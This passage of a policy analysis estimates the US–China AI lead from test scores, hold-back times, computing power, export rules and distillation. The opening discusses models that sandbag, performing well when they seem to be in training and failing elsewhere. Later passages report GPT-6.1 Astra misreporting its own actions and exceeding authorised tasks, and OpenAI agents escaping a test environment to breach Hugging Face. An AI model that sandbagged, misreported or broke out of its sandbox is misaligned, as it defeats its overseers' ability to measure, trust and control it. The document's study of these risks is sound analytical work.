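Locked models are a poorer stand-in for a model that sandbags because of its own aims. Cedar had learned to underperform automatically, whereas a model that had to work out when and how to fail might reveal this in its written reasoning and so be easier to catch. Such a model might also resist attempts to restore its performance. For example, it could perform well whenever it seemed to be in training, leaving nothing to correct, and keep failing elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues warn that locked models may be easier to restore than real sandbagging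 models. Their study also can't provide detection rates, because it covers only ten models, including those in the practice game, and one team of auditors.

Two experiments come closer to natural sandbagging. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to fail whenever a prompt suggested a test, without showing it which wrong answers to give. The model scored 85 percent in ordinary use and 4 percent when it recognised a test, and their edit recovered 99 percent of the difference. But when the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing from options, the edit failed in three of four attempts. In the other experiment, Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, was tested in a setting where it underperformed without being told to, and adding noise restored its full performance.

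Successful recovery in these experiments is therefore only moderate evidence that testers could restore the full performance of a model that sandbags for its own reasons. If retraining doesn't raise a model's score, the model may still have been sandbagging.

### Who can look inside a model

Testers can read answers, change prompts and look for scores below chance using a developer's ordinary service. They need the model's parameters to add noise, use probes, edit activations or change attention heads. They also need the parameters to retrain the model, unless the developer offers retraining as a service or does it for them.

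Any government can download an open-weight model and use all of these methods on it without asking the developer, but it needs the developer's consent to do the same with a closed model. Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' parameters and the leading American ones don't, so the United States can check most leading Chinese models more thoroughly than China can check American ones. American and British testers also have working relationships with American developers, who have already given CAISI versions of their models without the usual filters. China could get similar access only through an agreement.

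American officials can therefore test whether a Chinese model is better than it looks, but Chinese officials can't do the same for a closed American model. They have to treat its score as a minimum, so the American lead could be longer than they can measure.

The American advantage in access is partly theoretical. CAISI tested Chinese models without removing their trained-in refusals, and UK AISI made no special effort to bring out their full ability. Retraining also costs far more for a frontier model than for the models in these studies, most of which had 70 billion parameters or fewer. Chinese companies can end the advantage for future models by keeping them closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max.

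Dyer and colleagues propose a method for closed models that uses only a sequence of test scores. The method estimates whether the scores look more like those of a model that lacks a dangerous skill or those of one that is staying just below a threshold. So far they have tried it only on simulated agents. A Chinese tester who suspects that a closed American model is holding back therefore has to rely mainly on the model's answers, much as the auditors did when they misjudged four models out of five.

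## Unreleased models and evidence that does not come from tests

Chinese testers can send questions to a closed American model once it is released, but nobody outside the company can do so before then, so public comparisons leave out unreleased models. Some of these are stronger than any model in the comparisons. In September 2026 OpenAI described an internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. The same month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions in some tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks.

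### Hold-back time

Hold-back time is the time between when a country first has a model at some level of capability and when it first releases a model at that level, even if the released model is a different one. If OpenAI never releases GPT-6.1 Astra, the hold-back time still ends when an American developer releases a model at least as good.

Take one level of capability. Let E be the date on which a country first has a model at that level, and R the date on which it first releases one. The hold-back time is H = R − E. With L for the leader and F for the follower, the lead in released models is R_F − R_L, and the lead in existing models is

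E_F − E_L = (R_F − H_F) − (R_L − H_L) = (R_F − R_L) + H_L − H_F

A country's lead in existing models equals its lead in released models, plus the time its developers hold models back before release, minus the time the follower's developers do. Epoch AI estimates that released Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months. If American developers hold models back for six weeks and Chinese developers for two, the American lead in existing models is eight months. If Chinese developers instead held theirs back for four months, the lead would be four and a half months.

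The American cases show how much the time between building a model and releasing it can vary. An unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. In November the company was still promising a better version "in the coming months" (The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*). The more recent mathematics model had been in training since 28 August 2026, according to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*, and OpenAI began using it on famous open problems on 1 September.

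| American model | Known to exist by | Release | Time held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | July 2025 | none by November 2025 | at least 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | April 2026, restricted | about 6 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 1 September 2026 | none by 7 October 2026 | at least 5 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | shelved | unknown |

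These are times for single models. The national hold-back time is shorter if another American company released an equally capable model first.

Both dates can be hard to determine. The mathematics model was producing results while its training continued, so it did not come into existence on a single day. Releases can also be partial or temporary. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable and Mythos to comply with a directive from the Commerce Department, and restored it on 1 July (Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*). An analyst should count a restricted model as available when assessing what the American government could use, but not when assessing what an ordinary company could use.

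There is less evidence about unreleased Chinese models. Testers can reach a closed model such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max through the company's service, but they cannot test a model that has not been announced. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best ones internal for months. Its author therefore adds a personal estimate of two months to the American lead, which would bring the average to nine months. The estimate fits the American cases, but it would be wrong if a Chinese company or ministry were keeping a strong model secret.

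### What an advantage in computing power is worth

Computing power offers a way to judge models that nobody outside can test, because developers need a lot of it to build a strong one. Suppose that the leader has k times the follower's computing power, that computing power grows by a factor of c a year, and that better methods let developers get e times as much from the same chips each year. The follower then has the effective computing power that the leader had T months ago, where

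T = 12 × ln k / ln(c × e)

If the US has 16 times China's computing power, and each year computing power grows 5 times and efficiency 3 times, then China's lag is T = 12 × ln 16 / ln 15, or about 12 months. The efficiency figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's range for it is 1 to 50 times a year, which would put the lag anywhere from 21 months to 6. Faster progress in efficiency shortens the lag because it means the leader passed the follower's current level more recently.

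The ratio of 16 is also less reliable than it looks. It comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. 80,000 Hours gives it as the ratio between the two countries, but ChinaTalk describes it as a comparison of the top laboratories, including the computing power that Chinese ones rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and data on Chinese chip production to estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about 7. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, used a ratio of 5 in *Why America Wins*. The table converts each ratio into months, assuming that computing power grows fivefold each year.

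| Ratio | What it compares | Efficiency constant | Efficiency up 3 times a year | Efficiency up 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the two countries, by the AI Futures Project's figure | 12 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 7 | location of AI chips since 2022 | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| 16 | top laboratories | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| 50 | current production of AI computing power | 29 | 17 | 8.5 |

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of NVIDIA's H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total of roughly 2 million. The smuggling range alone could put that total anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million, a difference that corresponds to about two and a half months of lag, assuming efficiency grows threefold.

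The formula also assumes that both countries' methods are equally efficient at any given time. Chinese developers' methods might be more efficient, since a shortage of chips gives them a reason to economise, and DeepSeek's techniques for saving computing power are well known. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) doubts that this gives them an overall advantage, because richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay more for talent. If Chinese methods trailed by six months, the lag would be about two and a half months longer than the formula gives.

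DeepSeek's R1 allows a rough check of the formula. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the computing power of OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. The formula converts a tenfold difference into a lag of about ten months, but R1 came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. The error of about six months is close to the average lag in released models. One case doesn't refute the formula, especially since reasoning was a new method that gave large gains for little computing power.

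### A national stock is not a training run

Only some of a country's AI chips are used to train models, because the chips are divided among companies, and each company also uses its share to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, and over the year it split its computing power roughly evenly between serving users and research, which includes training (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*). Most of the research share goes to experiments, so the final training run of any one model uses only a small part of the American stock of chips.

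A government could divide its chips differently. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 850,000 H100s for research, half its total. If Beijing had put half of China's roughly 2 million into one project, that project would have had slightly more. The AI Futures Project likewise argues that China could catch up, or even lead, by concentrating its computing power better than the US. It also estimates that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's advanced computing power, so China was far from such concentration.

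China's chips are of many kinds and are spread across many data centres, some of them abroad, but the calculation treats them as if they were all in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. A large secret project would also take chips away from companies that already complain of shortages, and people would probably notice. Still, the national ratio alone is not enough to rule out a strong hidden model.

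A country's total stock of chips is better evidence of how widely it can use its models than of how good its best model is. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim predicted in 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, but argued that the American advantage in total chips would still matter for the economy. China did not catch up in 2025 on Epoch AI's index, but Heim's distinction between a single model and a national stock of chips still holds.

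### Late releases and the rule of 19 November

In November 2026 Reuters reported that Z.ai was behind schedule and that Moonshot could face a long delay if it lost its overseas computing power. According to the report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, and at the time of the report Z.ai hoped to finish training it by the end of the year. A person familiar with the matter said American restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's main releases have come every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If Moonshot loses all access to overseas computing power, it expects an interval of 12 months or more, which would move Kimi K4 from January 2027 to around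 the middle of that year.

The restrictions come from a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Earlier controls covered chip shipments to China but left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in the export rules (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Reuters puts this at about 750 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if a data centre starts using them for such customers. Operators that were already providing this service have 90 days to get a licence.

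*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) reports that IFP estimates remote access could make up a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Losing a quarter would raise the ratio from 16 to about 21. With efficiency growing threefold, the formula gives an increase in the lag of only 1.3 months for losing a quarter and 1.8 months for losing a third. These figures assume that no operator gets a licence and nobody evades the rule.

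Moonshot's own estimate of the delay, six months, is much larger because the company depends heavily on rented chips from overseas. Companies with more chips at home would lose less time. A delay at Moonshot lengthens the national lag only if no other Chinese developer fills the gap. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says can match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. However, its GLM-5.5 was late.

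Such reports are still useful evidence because they cover unreleased models, which a gap in released scores does not. GLM-5.5 was still in training, so its delay postponed E_F in the formula for hold-back time and could lengthen the lead in existing models. GPT-6.1 Astra already existed when OpenAI shelved it, so its delay lengthened the American hold-back time. An outsider who saw only the missed release dates might take both as signs of slower progress.

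The Reuters report relies on anonymous sources, and neither company had responded by publication. Companies also miss schedules for many ordinary reasons. The rule had been in force for only days, so most of the reported delay is a forecast.

### The evidence for distillation

The sources told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had also slowed both companies. How much Chinese developers rely on distillation matters for the lead because a follower that learns from the leader's models may slow down when it loses access to them.

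The accusations have grown more detailed over 2026. In February Anthropic reported about 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and Chinese companies it suspected of distillation, roughly 13 million of them with MiniMax. By September its count was nearly 200 million, including 151 million from Alibaba in three months. Better detection may explain part of the increase. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot, and in June it suspended users connected to Alibaba. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable (The Decoder). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities" (The Korea Times).

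Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Beijing called the accusations unfounded and said distillation was common practice. More than 20 American companies, including NVIDIA, Meta and Microsoft, published a letter opposing a ban on open-weight models. They rejected the charge that Kimi was based on stolen material, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*.

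Part of the dispute is about terminology. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for capabilities extracted at scale through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary. Chinese officials can defend distillation in general without addressing how companies got access. Legality doesn't matter for measuring a lead, because a model learns as much whether or not the access was authorised.

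Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that the use of American models' outputs had spread from universities to industry (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). The documents mostly describe training smaller models, so they are weaker evidence of how Chinese companies build their best ones. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, though a model could also learn to do the latter from chatbot text on the internet. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate that there was "strong evidence" of training on American models' outputs.

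There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but how much they gain is far less clear. One small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. IFP estimates that distillation gains China as a whole about six and a half months, and compares this to giving it four times as many chips. Four times the computing power is worth about six months by the formula above, so the two descriptions roughly agree.

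IFP's calculation starts from an expected lag of 13 months and subtracts six and a half months, which leaves almost exactly the lag that testers observe. This match is only modest support for the calculation, because the starting figure is so uncertain. If the difference in computing power accounted for a lag of only nine months, the same subtraction would leave two and a half months. IFP drew on experiments in which DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, but these are weak evidence for an estimate about whole companies.

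The 2026 essay *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* argues that outsiders exaggerate the effect of distillation. It accepts that outputs from frontier models help a developer get started on reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Epoch AI partly agrees, because reasoning across many kinds of task usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but does not close it.

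### How copying distorts a measured lag

Copying another model saves a developer much more computing power on some skills than on others. When researchers distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, they saved several-fold on the GPQA science questions and more than a hundredfold on the MATH mathematics test. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged". If developers collect outputs for tasks like those in well-known benchmarks, their models will tend to gain more on those tests than on new ones. Unlike contamination, this can happen without any test question entering the training data.

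A White House memorandum of April 2026 made the stronger claim that such models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" but do not match the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, responds that this is no longer consistently true and gives the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weak results at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so a developer who collected Claude's outputs would get few examples of them. UK AISI and CAISI tested American models with those filters off, so they measured skills that nobody could easily have copied. This explanation is plausible for Kimi K3 but doesn't fit every Chinese model, since GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in cybersecurity than it was overall.

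DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores are equally hard to interpret. They nearly matched those of GPT-5.4 mini on one public and one private programming test, and Epoch AI describes OpenAI's mini models as distilled from larger ones. V4's scores therefore fit a distilled model and a merely weaker one equally well. To tell which it is, a tester would need to compare V4 with a model of similar strength whose developer had not used distillation.

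Copying also affects forecasts, because the follower's lag may depend on its access to the leader. A developer can copy a model only after its release, and then has to collect outputs and train on them. Epoch AI allows an illustrative three months for a training run. On that assumption, if an American developer held a model back for six weeks, a Chinese copy would appear at least four and a half months after the original was finished. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying could keep narrowing the gap but was unlikely to put ByteDance ahead (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*).

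American companies are now trying to end this access by hiding their models' full reasoning and using filters to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that these measures cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also helps less in programming, where the model's code and actions remain visible. One Reuters source says Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead.

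If the safeguards work, the lag could grow beyond its historical average of seven months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that it could almost double without distillation. He starts from a lag of three to six months, so his upper figure is close to ChinaTalk's 13 or 14 months.

The effect of a longer hold-back time also depends on how much the follower relies on the leader. Suppose American developers held back every model for six more months but kept developing new ones at the same speed. The table shows how the American lead would change, depending on how much of that delay passes through to Chinese development.

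| Share of the delay passed on to China | Lead in released models | Lead in existing models |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 months shorter | unchanged |
| half | 3 months shorter | 3 months longer |
| all | unchanged | 6 months longer |

ChinaTalk expects a result near the bottom of the table, with a release delay for safety testing reducing the US lead only slightly, because Chinese developers would have only older models to learn from. If Chinese developers rely mainly on their own research, the result would be near the top, and public charts would show China catching up even though the US lead in existing models had not changed.

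### Discoveries and break-ins

Results outside tests can show what an unreleased model can do, and they have no maximum score. FrontierMath Tier 4 was saturated by September 2026, so it could not have shown that OpenAI's internal model was better than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI instead announced that the internal model had solved a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for about 90 years. OpenAI checked the proof with Lean, a programming language that verifies each step.

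The result is strong evidence that the model can do some exceptionally hard mathematics, but it doesn't measure the model's ability alone. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents in parallel at a cost of millions of dollars, and a company with less computing power might have failed with an equally good model. Two mathematicians working on a related problem had also made rapid progress with several AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the choice of model may not fully explain the result.

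Developers also decide which results to announce. The mathematician Terence Tao complained that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from its internal model, along with the number of problems the model had tried (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). If each family counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9 percent. That rate is much more informative than a list of successes, although OpenAI chose the problems and outside experts have not reviewed all the proofs.

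To estimate a lead from such a result, an analyst would have to wait until a Chinese model could do the same. By then the published proof might be in that model's training data. A fairer comparison would give both countries' models new open problems and the same computing budget, but that would again be a test, and it would require access to the unreleased model. The lack of a comparable Chinese announcement is only weak evidence of a lead, since Chinese developers may not have tried anything similar or may not have disclosed their results.

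Evidence from cyber incidents has the same strengths and weaknesses. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder initially reported that Hugging Face had fended them off, but a later independent investigation found that the agents had breached its systems. A break-in at a real company can show how agents perform against active defenders, which simulated networks such as The Last Ones don't have.

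The public learned the details because Hugging Face disclosed the attack and OpenAI let outsiders investigate. A similar incident at a Chinese developer might stay secret. A count of known incidents would therefore measure openness as well as skill. Criminals' choice of model is also a poor guide to capability, because they may prefer a weaker open-weight model whose safeguards they can remove.

### The missile gap

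American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in the late 1950s, when they had to estimate how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had but could not see most of the country. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had shown that Soviet rockets were powerful enough to reach another continent. The agencies knew less about how many missiles the Soviet Union was deploying, so they relied heavily on estimates of what its industry could build.

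| Date of the estimate | Estimated Soviet intercontinental missile force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | possibly 100 missiles in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The 500 missiles projected in 1958 were at least 20 times the number of launchers the agencies counted three years later. Even the final estimate was probably too high, since historians now think the Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers ready. Politicians had warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, although the US was ahead.

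The agencies were right that Soviet industry could build many missiles. But the first Soviet model was large and slow to prepare for launch, and the Soviet Union deployed very few while it developed a better one. Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about mass production made the high estimates easier to believe. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, usually argued for the highest figures.

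Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier flights combined. Over the next year, satellite photographs showed that many suspected launch sites were empty, and information from a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky, supported the lower estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

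Estimates of AI capability based on computing power have the same weakness as the 1958 estimate, because they can show what a country could build but not what it chose to build. A Chinese analyst who assumed that the US put all its chips into one secret model would overestimate the American frontier. An American analyst who assumed that China will always divide its smaller stock of chips among many companies could underestimate China's.

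The correction would also be harder today. Analysts could count missiles in satellite photographs of launch sites. Satellite photographs of data centres show the facilities used to build AI models, but not whether a model inside is the best in the world or a year behind.

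## Building an estimate that allows for these errors

An estimate of a lead has to combine test scores with assumptions about what the tests miss. If an analyst lists the two separately, readers who disagree with an assumption can change it and recalculate the lead.

### A procedure in seven steps

1. Decide which lead to measure: in released models, in existing models or in the use of AI, and in which field. A defence ministry needs the lead in existing models, while a company choosing a supplier needs the lead in released ones.
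2. Choose the tests before seeing any results, and keep the tasks private. The tester can publish a hash, a short code computed from the task files, to prove later that nobody changed them. The tasks must also be hard enough for the leader. If the leader is 460 points ahead on CAISI's scale, as GPT-5.5 was of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most informative tasks are those that the leader solves about 79 percent of the time and the follower about 21 percent. The older models that the follower might match have to take the same tests.
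3. Run both sides' models under equal conditions, then under the best conditions the tester can find, with the same effort for each side. If the results give different leads, publish both.
4. Retrain the open-weight models to bring out any hidden ability, and the older American model that sets the date as well. If its developer won't help, the lag after retraining is only a minimum.
5. Report the gap as a minimum if the leader is near a test's ceiling or the follower is near its floor.
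6. For a lead in existing models, add the leader's hold-back time and subtract the follower's.
7. Publish a range for each field, together with the assumptions. Anyone who also publishes an overall figure should give the weights.

Testers already do parts of this. CAISI commits to its tests in advance, ARC Prize publishes scores under equal and best conditions, and UK AISI gives a separate range for cybersecurity. No published estimate appears to include all seven steps. Retraining a frontier model is probably the most expensive part, and estimating hold-back times involves the most guesswork.

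### A worked example

The inputs below are illustrative assumptions, in months. Each margin is one standard deviation, so the true value should fall within it about two times in three.

| Quantity | Assumed value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in released models | 6.5 ± 1.5 | close to several published figures, which vary with the method |
| American hold-back time | 2 ± 1 | about six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview, longer for some other models |
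| Chinese hold-back time | 1 ± 1 | Chinese laboratories seem to release quickly, but the evidence is thin |
| Net effect of sandbagging | 0 ± 1 | no known case, but testers can't rule it out |

The lead in existing models is then

6.5 + 2 − 1 + 0 = 7.5 months

If the four errors are independent, some will probably cancel others, so the analyst adds their squares and takes the square root:

√(1.5² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5.25 = 2.3 months

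The estimate is 7.5 ± 2.3 months, or roughly 5 to 10. A 95 percent range is about twice as wide, from 3 to 12 months.

The corrections move the central figure by only one month, but they widen the margin of error from 1.5 months to 2.3. If better benchmarks halved the error in the released-model lag, the total margin would still be 1.9 months. If testers learned the exact American hold-back time instead, it would be 2.1.

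### When the errors are related

The square-root rule fails if one mistake affects several inputs. If the analyst tends to date the completion of models too late, both hold-back times come out too short, and the errors cancel because the formula subtracts one time from the other. The errors add up if American developers hold models back longer than assumed and Chinese developers release theirs sooner to take advantage.

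| Assumption | Lead in months |
|---|---|
| All errors independent | 7.5 ± 2.3 |
| Hold-back errors always in the same direction | 7.5 ± 1.8 |
| Hold-back errors always in opposite directions | 7.5 ± 2.7 |
| All four errors push the lead the same way | 7.5 ± 4.5 |
| Only the Chinese model hides ability, worth 1 ± 1 months | 6.5 ± 2.3 |
| Only the older American model hides ability, worth 1 ± 1 months | 8.5 ± 2.3 |

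The last two rows show that hiding on only one side shifts the central estimate as well as adding to the error. American testers can partly settle which row applies by retraining the Chinese model. Any ability still hidden after that is more likely to be in the American model, so the estimate is more likely to understate the lead than to overstate it.

A longer Chinese hold-back time, by contrast, would shorten the lead. The hold-back time can't be negative, but a secret model could make it much longer than a month, which a margin of one month on either side doesn't cover. If it were actually six months, the lead would be 2.5 months instead of 7.5. An analyst who thinks a secret Chinese model is a serious possibility should publish a separate estimate for that case, because slightly widening the margin would not convey it.

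### Tasks that people have timed

Fixed benchmarks become less useful as models improve, so testers have looked for measures that stay meaningful. One is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. When Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. That conclusion doesn't depend on how well American models perform.

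The 20 hours may not apply to a real company. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path for the attack.

Human times also take a lot of work to collect. If three people attempt each of 30 tasks, and each attempt takes 40 hours, the total is 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Few testers do this, and even METR relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks. Timed tasks therefore work best as a supplement that explains a lag in practical terms, for example by naming a day-long task that American models can do and Chinese models can't.

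### Contests on new problems

In a head-to-head contest, both sides' models try to solve the same new problems on the same day. Nobody can have trained on the answers. Contests also make it unnecessary to know how hard the problems are. Under the one-parameter model that CAISI uses, the two models' chances on any problem satisfy

P(A solves it and B fails) / P(B solves it and A fails) = e^(θA − θB)

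The difficulty δ cancels out, so only the problems that exactly one model solves help estimate the gap. Suppose there are 40 such problems, 37 solved by the American model and three by the Chinese model. The American model's odds of solving a given problem are then about 12 times the Chinese model's, which is 436 points on CAISI's scale, or 7.7 months at 57 points a month. The standard error is 1.8 months, mostly because the Chinese model solved only three of the 40.

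The organisers could avoid the conversion into points by entering older American models too. If the Chinese model wins about as often as it loses against one of them, that model's age is the lag.

Contest results still depend on which problems the organisers choose, and they can use each problem only once. A model can underperform in a contest as easily as in a test. The organisers also need enough problems that only one model solves, and when two models are very unequal, the weaker one wins few of these. But contests are probably the best replacement for fixed benchmarks in mathematics and programming, where people write new problems all the time and a computer can check the answers.

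### Trials with people

An assistance trial measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to an American model, a Chinese model or no model, give them all the same work, and compare the results. This comes closest to measuring what many officials want to know, such as whether a model would help an amateur do something dangerous. It also counts refusals sensibly, since a model that refuses to help gives the user no advantage.

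These trials need many participants. Suppose half the people succeed with one model and 60 percent succeed with the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers need about 385 people in each group, or more than 1,100 for a trial with three groups. A trial that takes six months to run and analyse would last nearly as long as the lead, so both countries would already have replaced the models it tested.

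The most rigorous studies of whether AI could help people develop biological weapons have not included Chinese models, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of an American think tank's report. The report relies partly on a written test instead. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on text-only questions about practical virology, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. A good score on such questions doesn't show how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

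### Joint testing by two governments

The assessment of Kimi K3 is the main example so far of two governments testing a Chinese model together. The British and American testers published it on 23 July 2026, seven days after the model's release. A second agency can share the work and catch mistakes, and a British result is harder to dismiss as American advocacy.

One government may also find it harder to hold back the results of a joint test. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. The US and nine other governments already share evaluation methods, so more joint tests could build on those methods.

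Money limits how many models the agencies can cover. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo that argues for mandatory testing before release, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers it too small for systematic assessments. Joint testing by allies also can't satisfy Chinese critics, who may suspect both agencies of wanting an American lead. To satisfy them, a Chinese institute would have to take part or run the same tests itself.

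### Assessments within 72 hours

In June 2026, *Red Lines*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. By then the department had published three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release and after its staff had finished the technical analysis. By mid-August the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had released five, according to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).

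The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have adopted the 72-hour deadline, and even the Kimi K3 assessment took more than twice that long. Three days is enough to run automated tests, but not to retrain a large model, try several harnesses or check many transcripts for cheating. If a 72-hour test doubled the error in the released-model lag to three months, the estimate in the worked example would become 7.5 ± 3.5 months. A tester could publish that as a provisional figure and replace it a month later.

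CNAS wants the assessments for a different purpose. It argues that officials should ask what Chinese systems can do instead of how far behind they are, because policy based on rankings "breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows". A Chinese model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. The argument is strong for defence but applies less to a proposed American slowdown, whose effect depends on how long China would need to catch up.

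### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with some of the access its staff have. They could help with the part of the estimate that public tests can't cover. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, while companies may use earlier versions internally long before then.

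On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR such access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute, but it can't veto METR's findings. Other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and need approval to publish.

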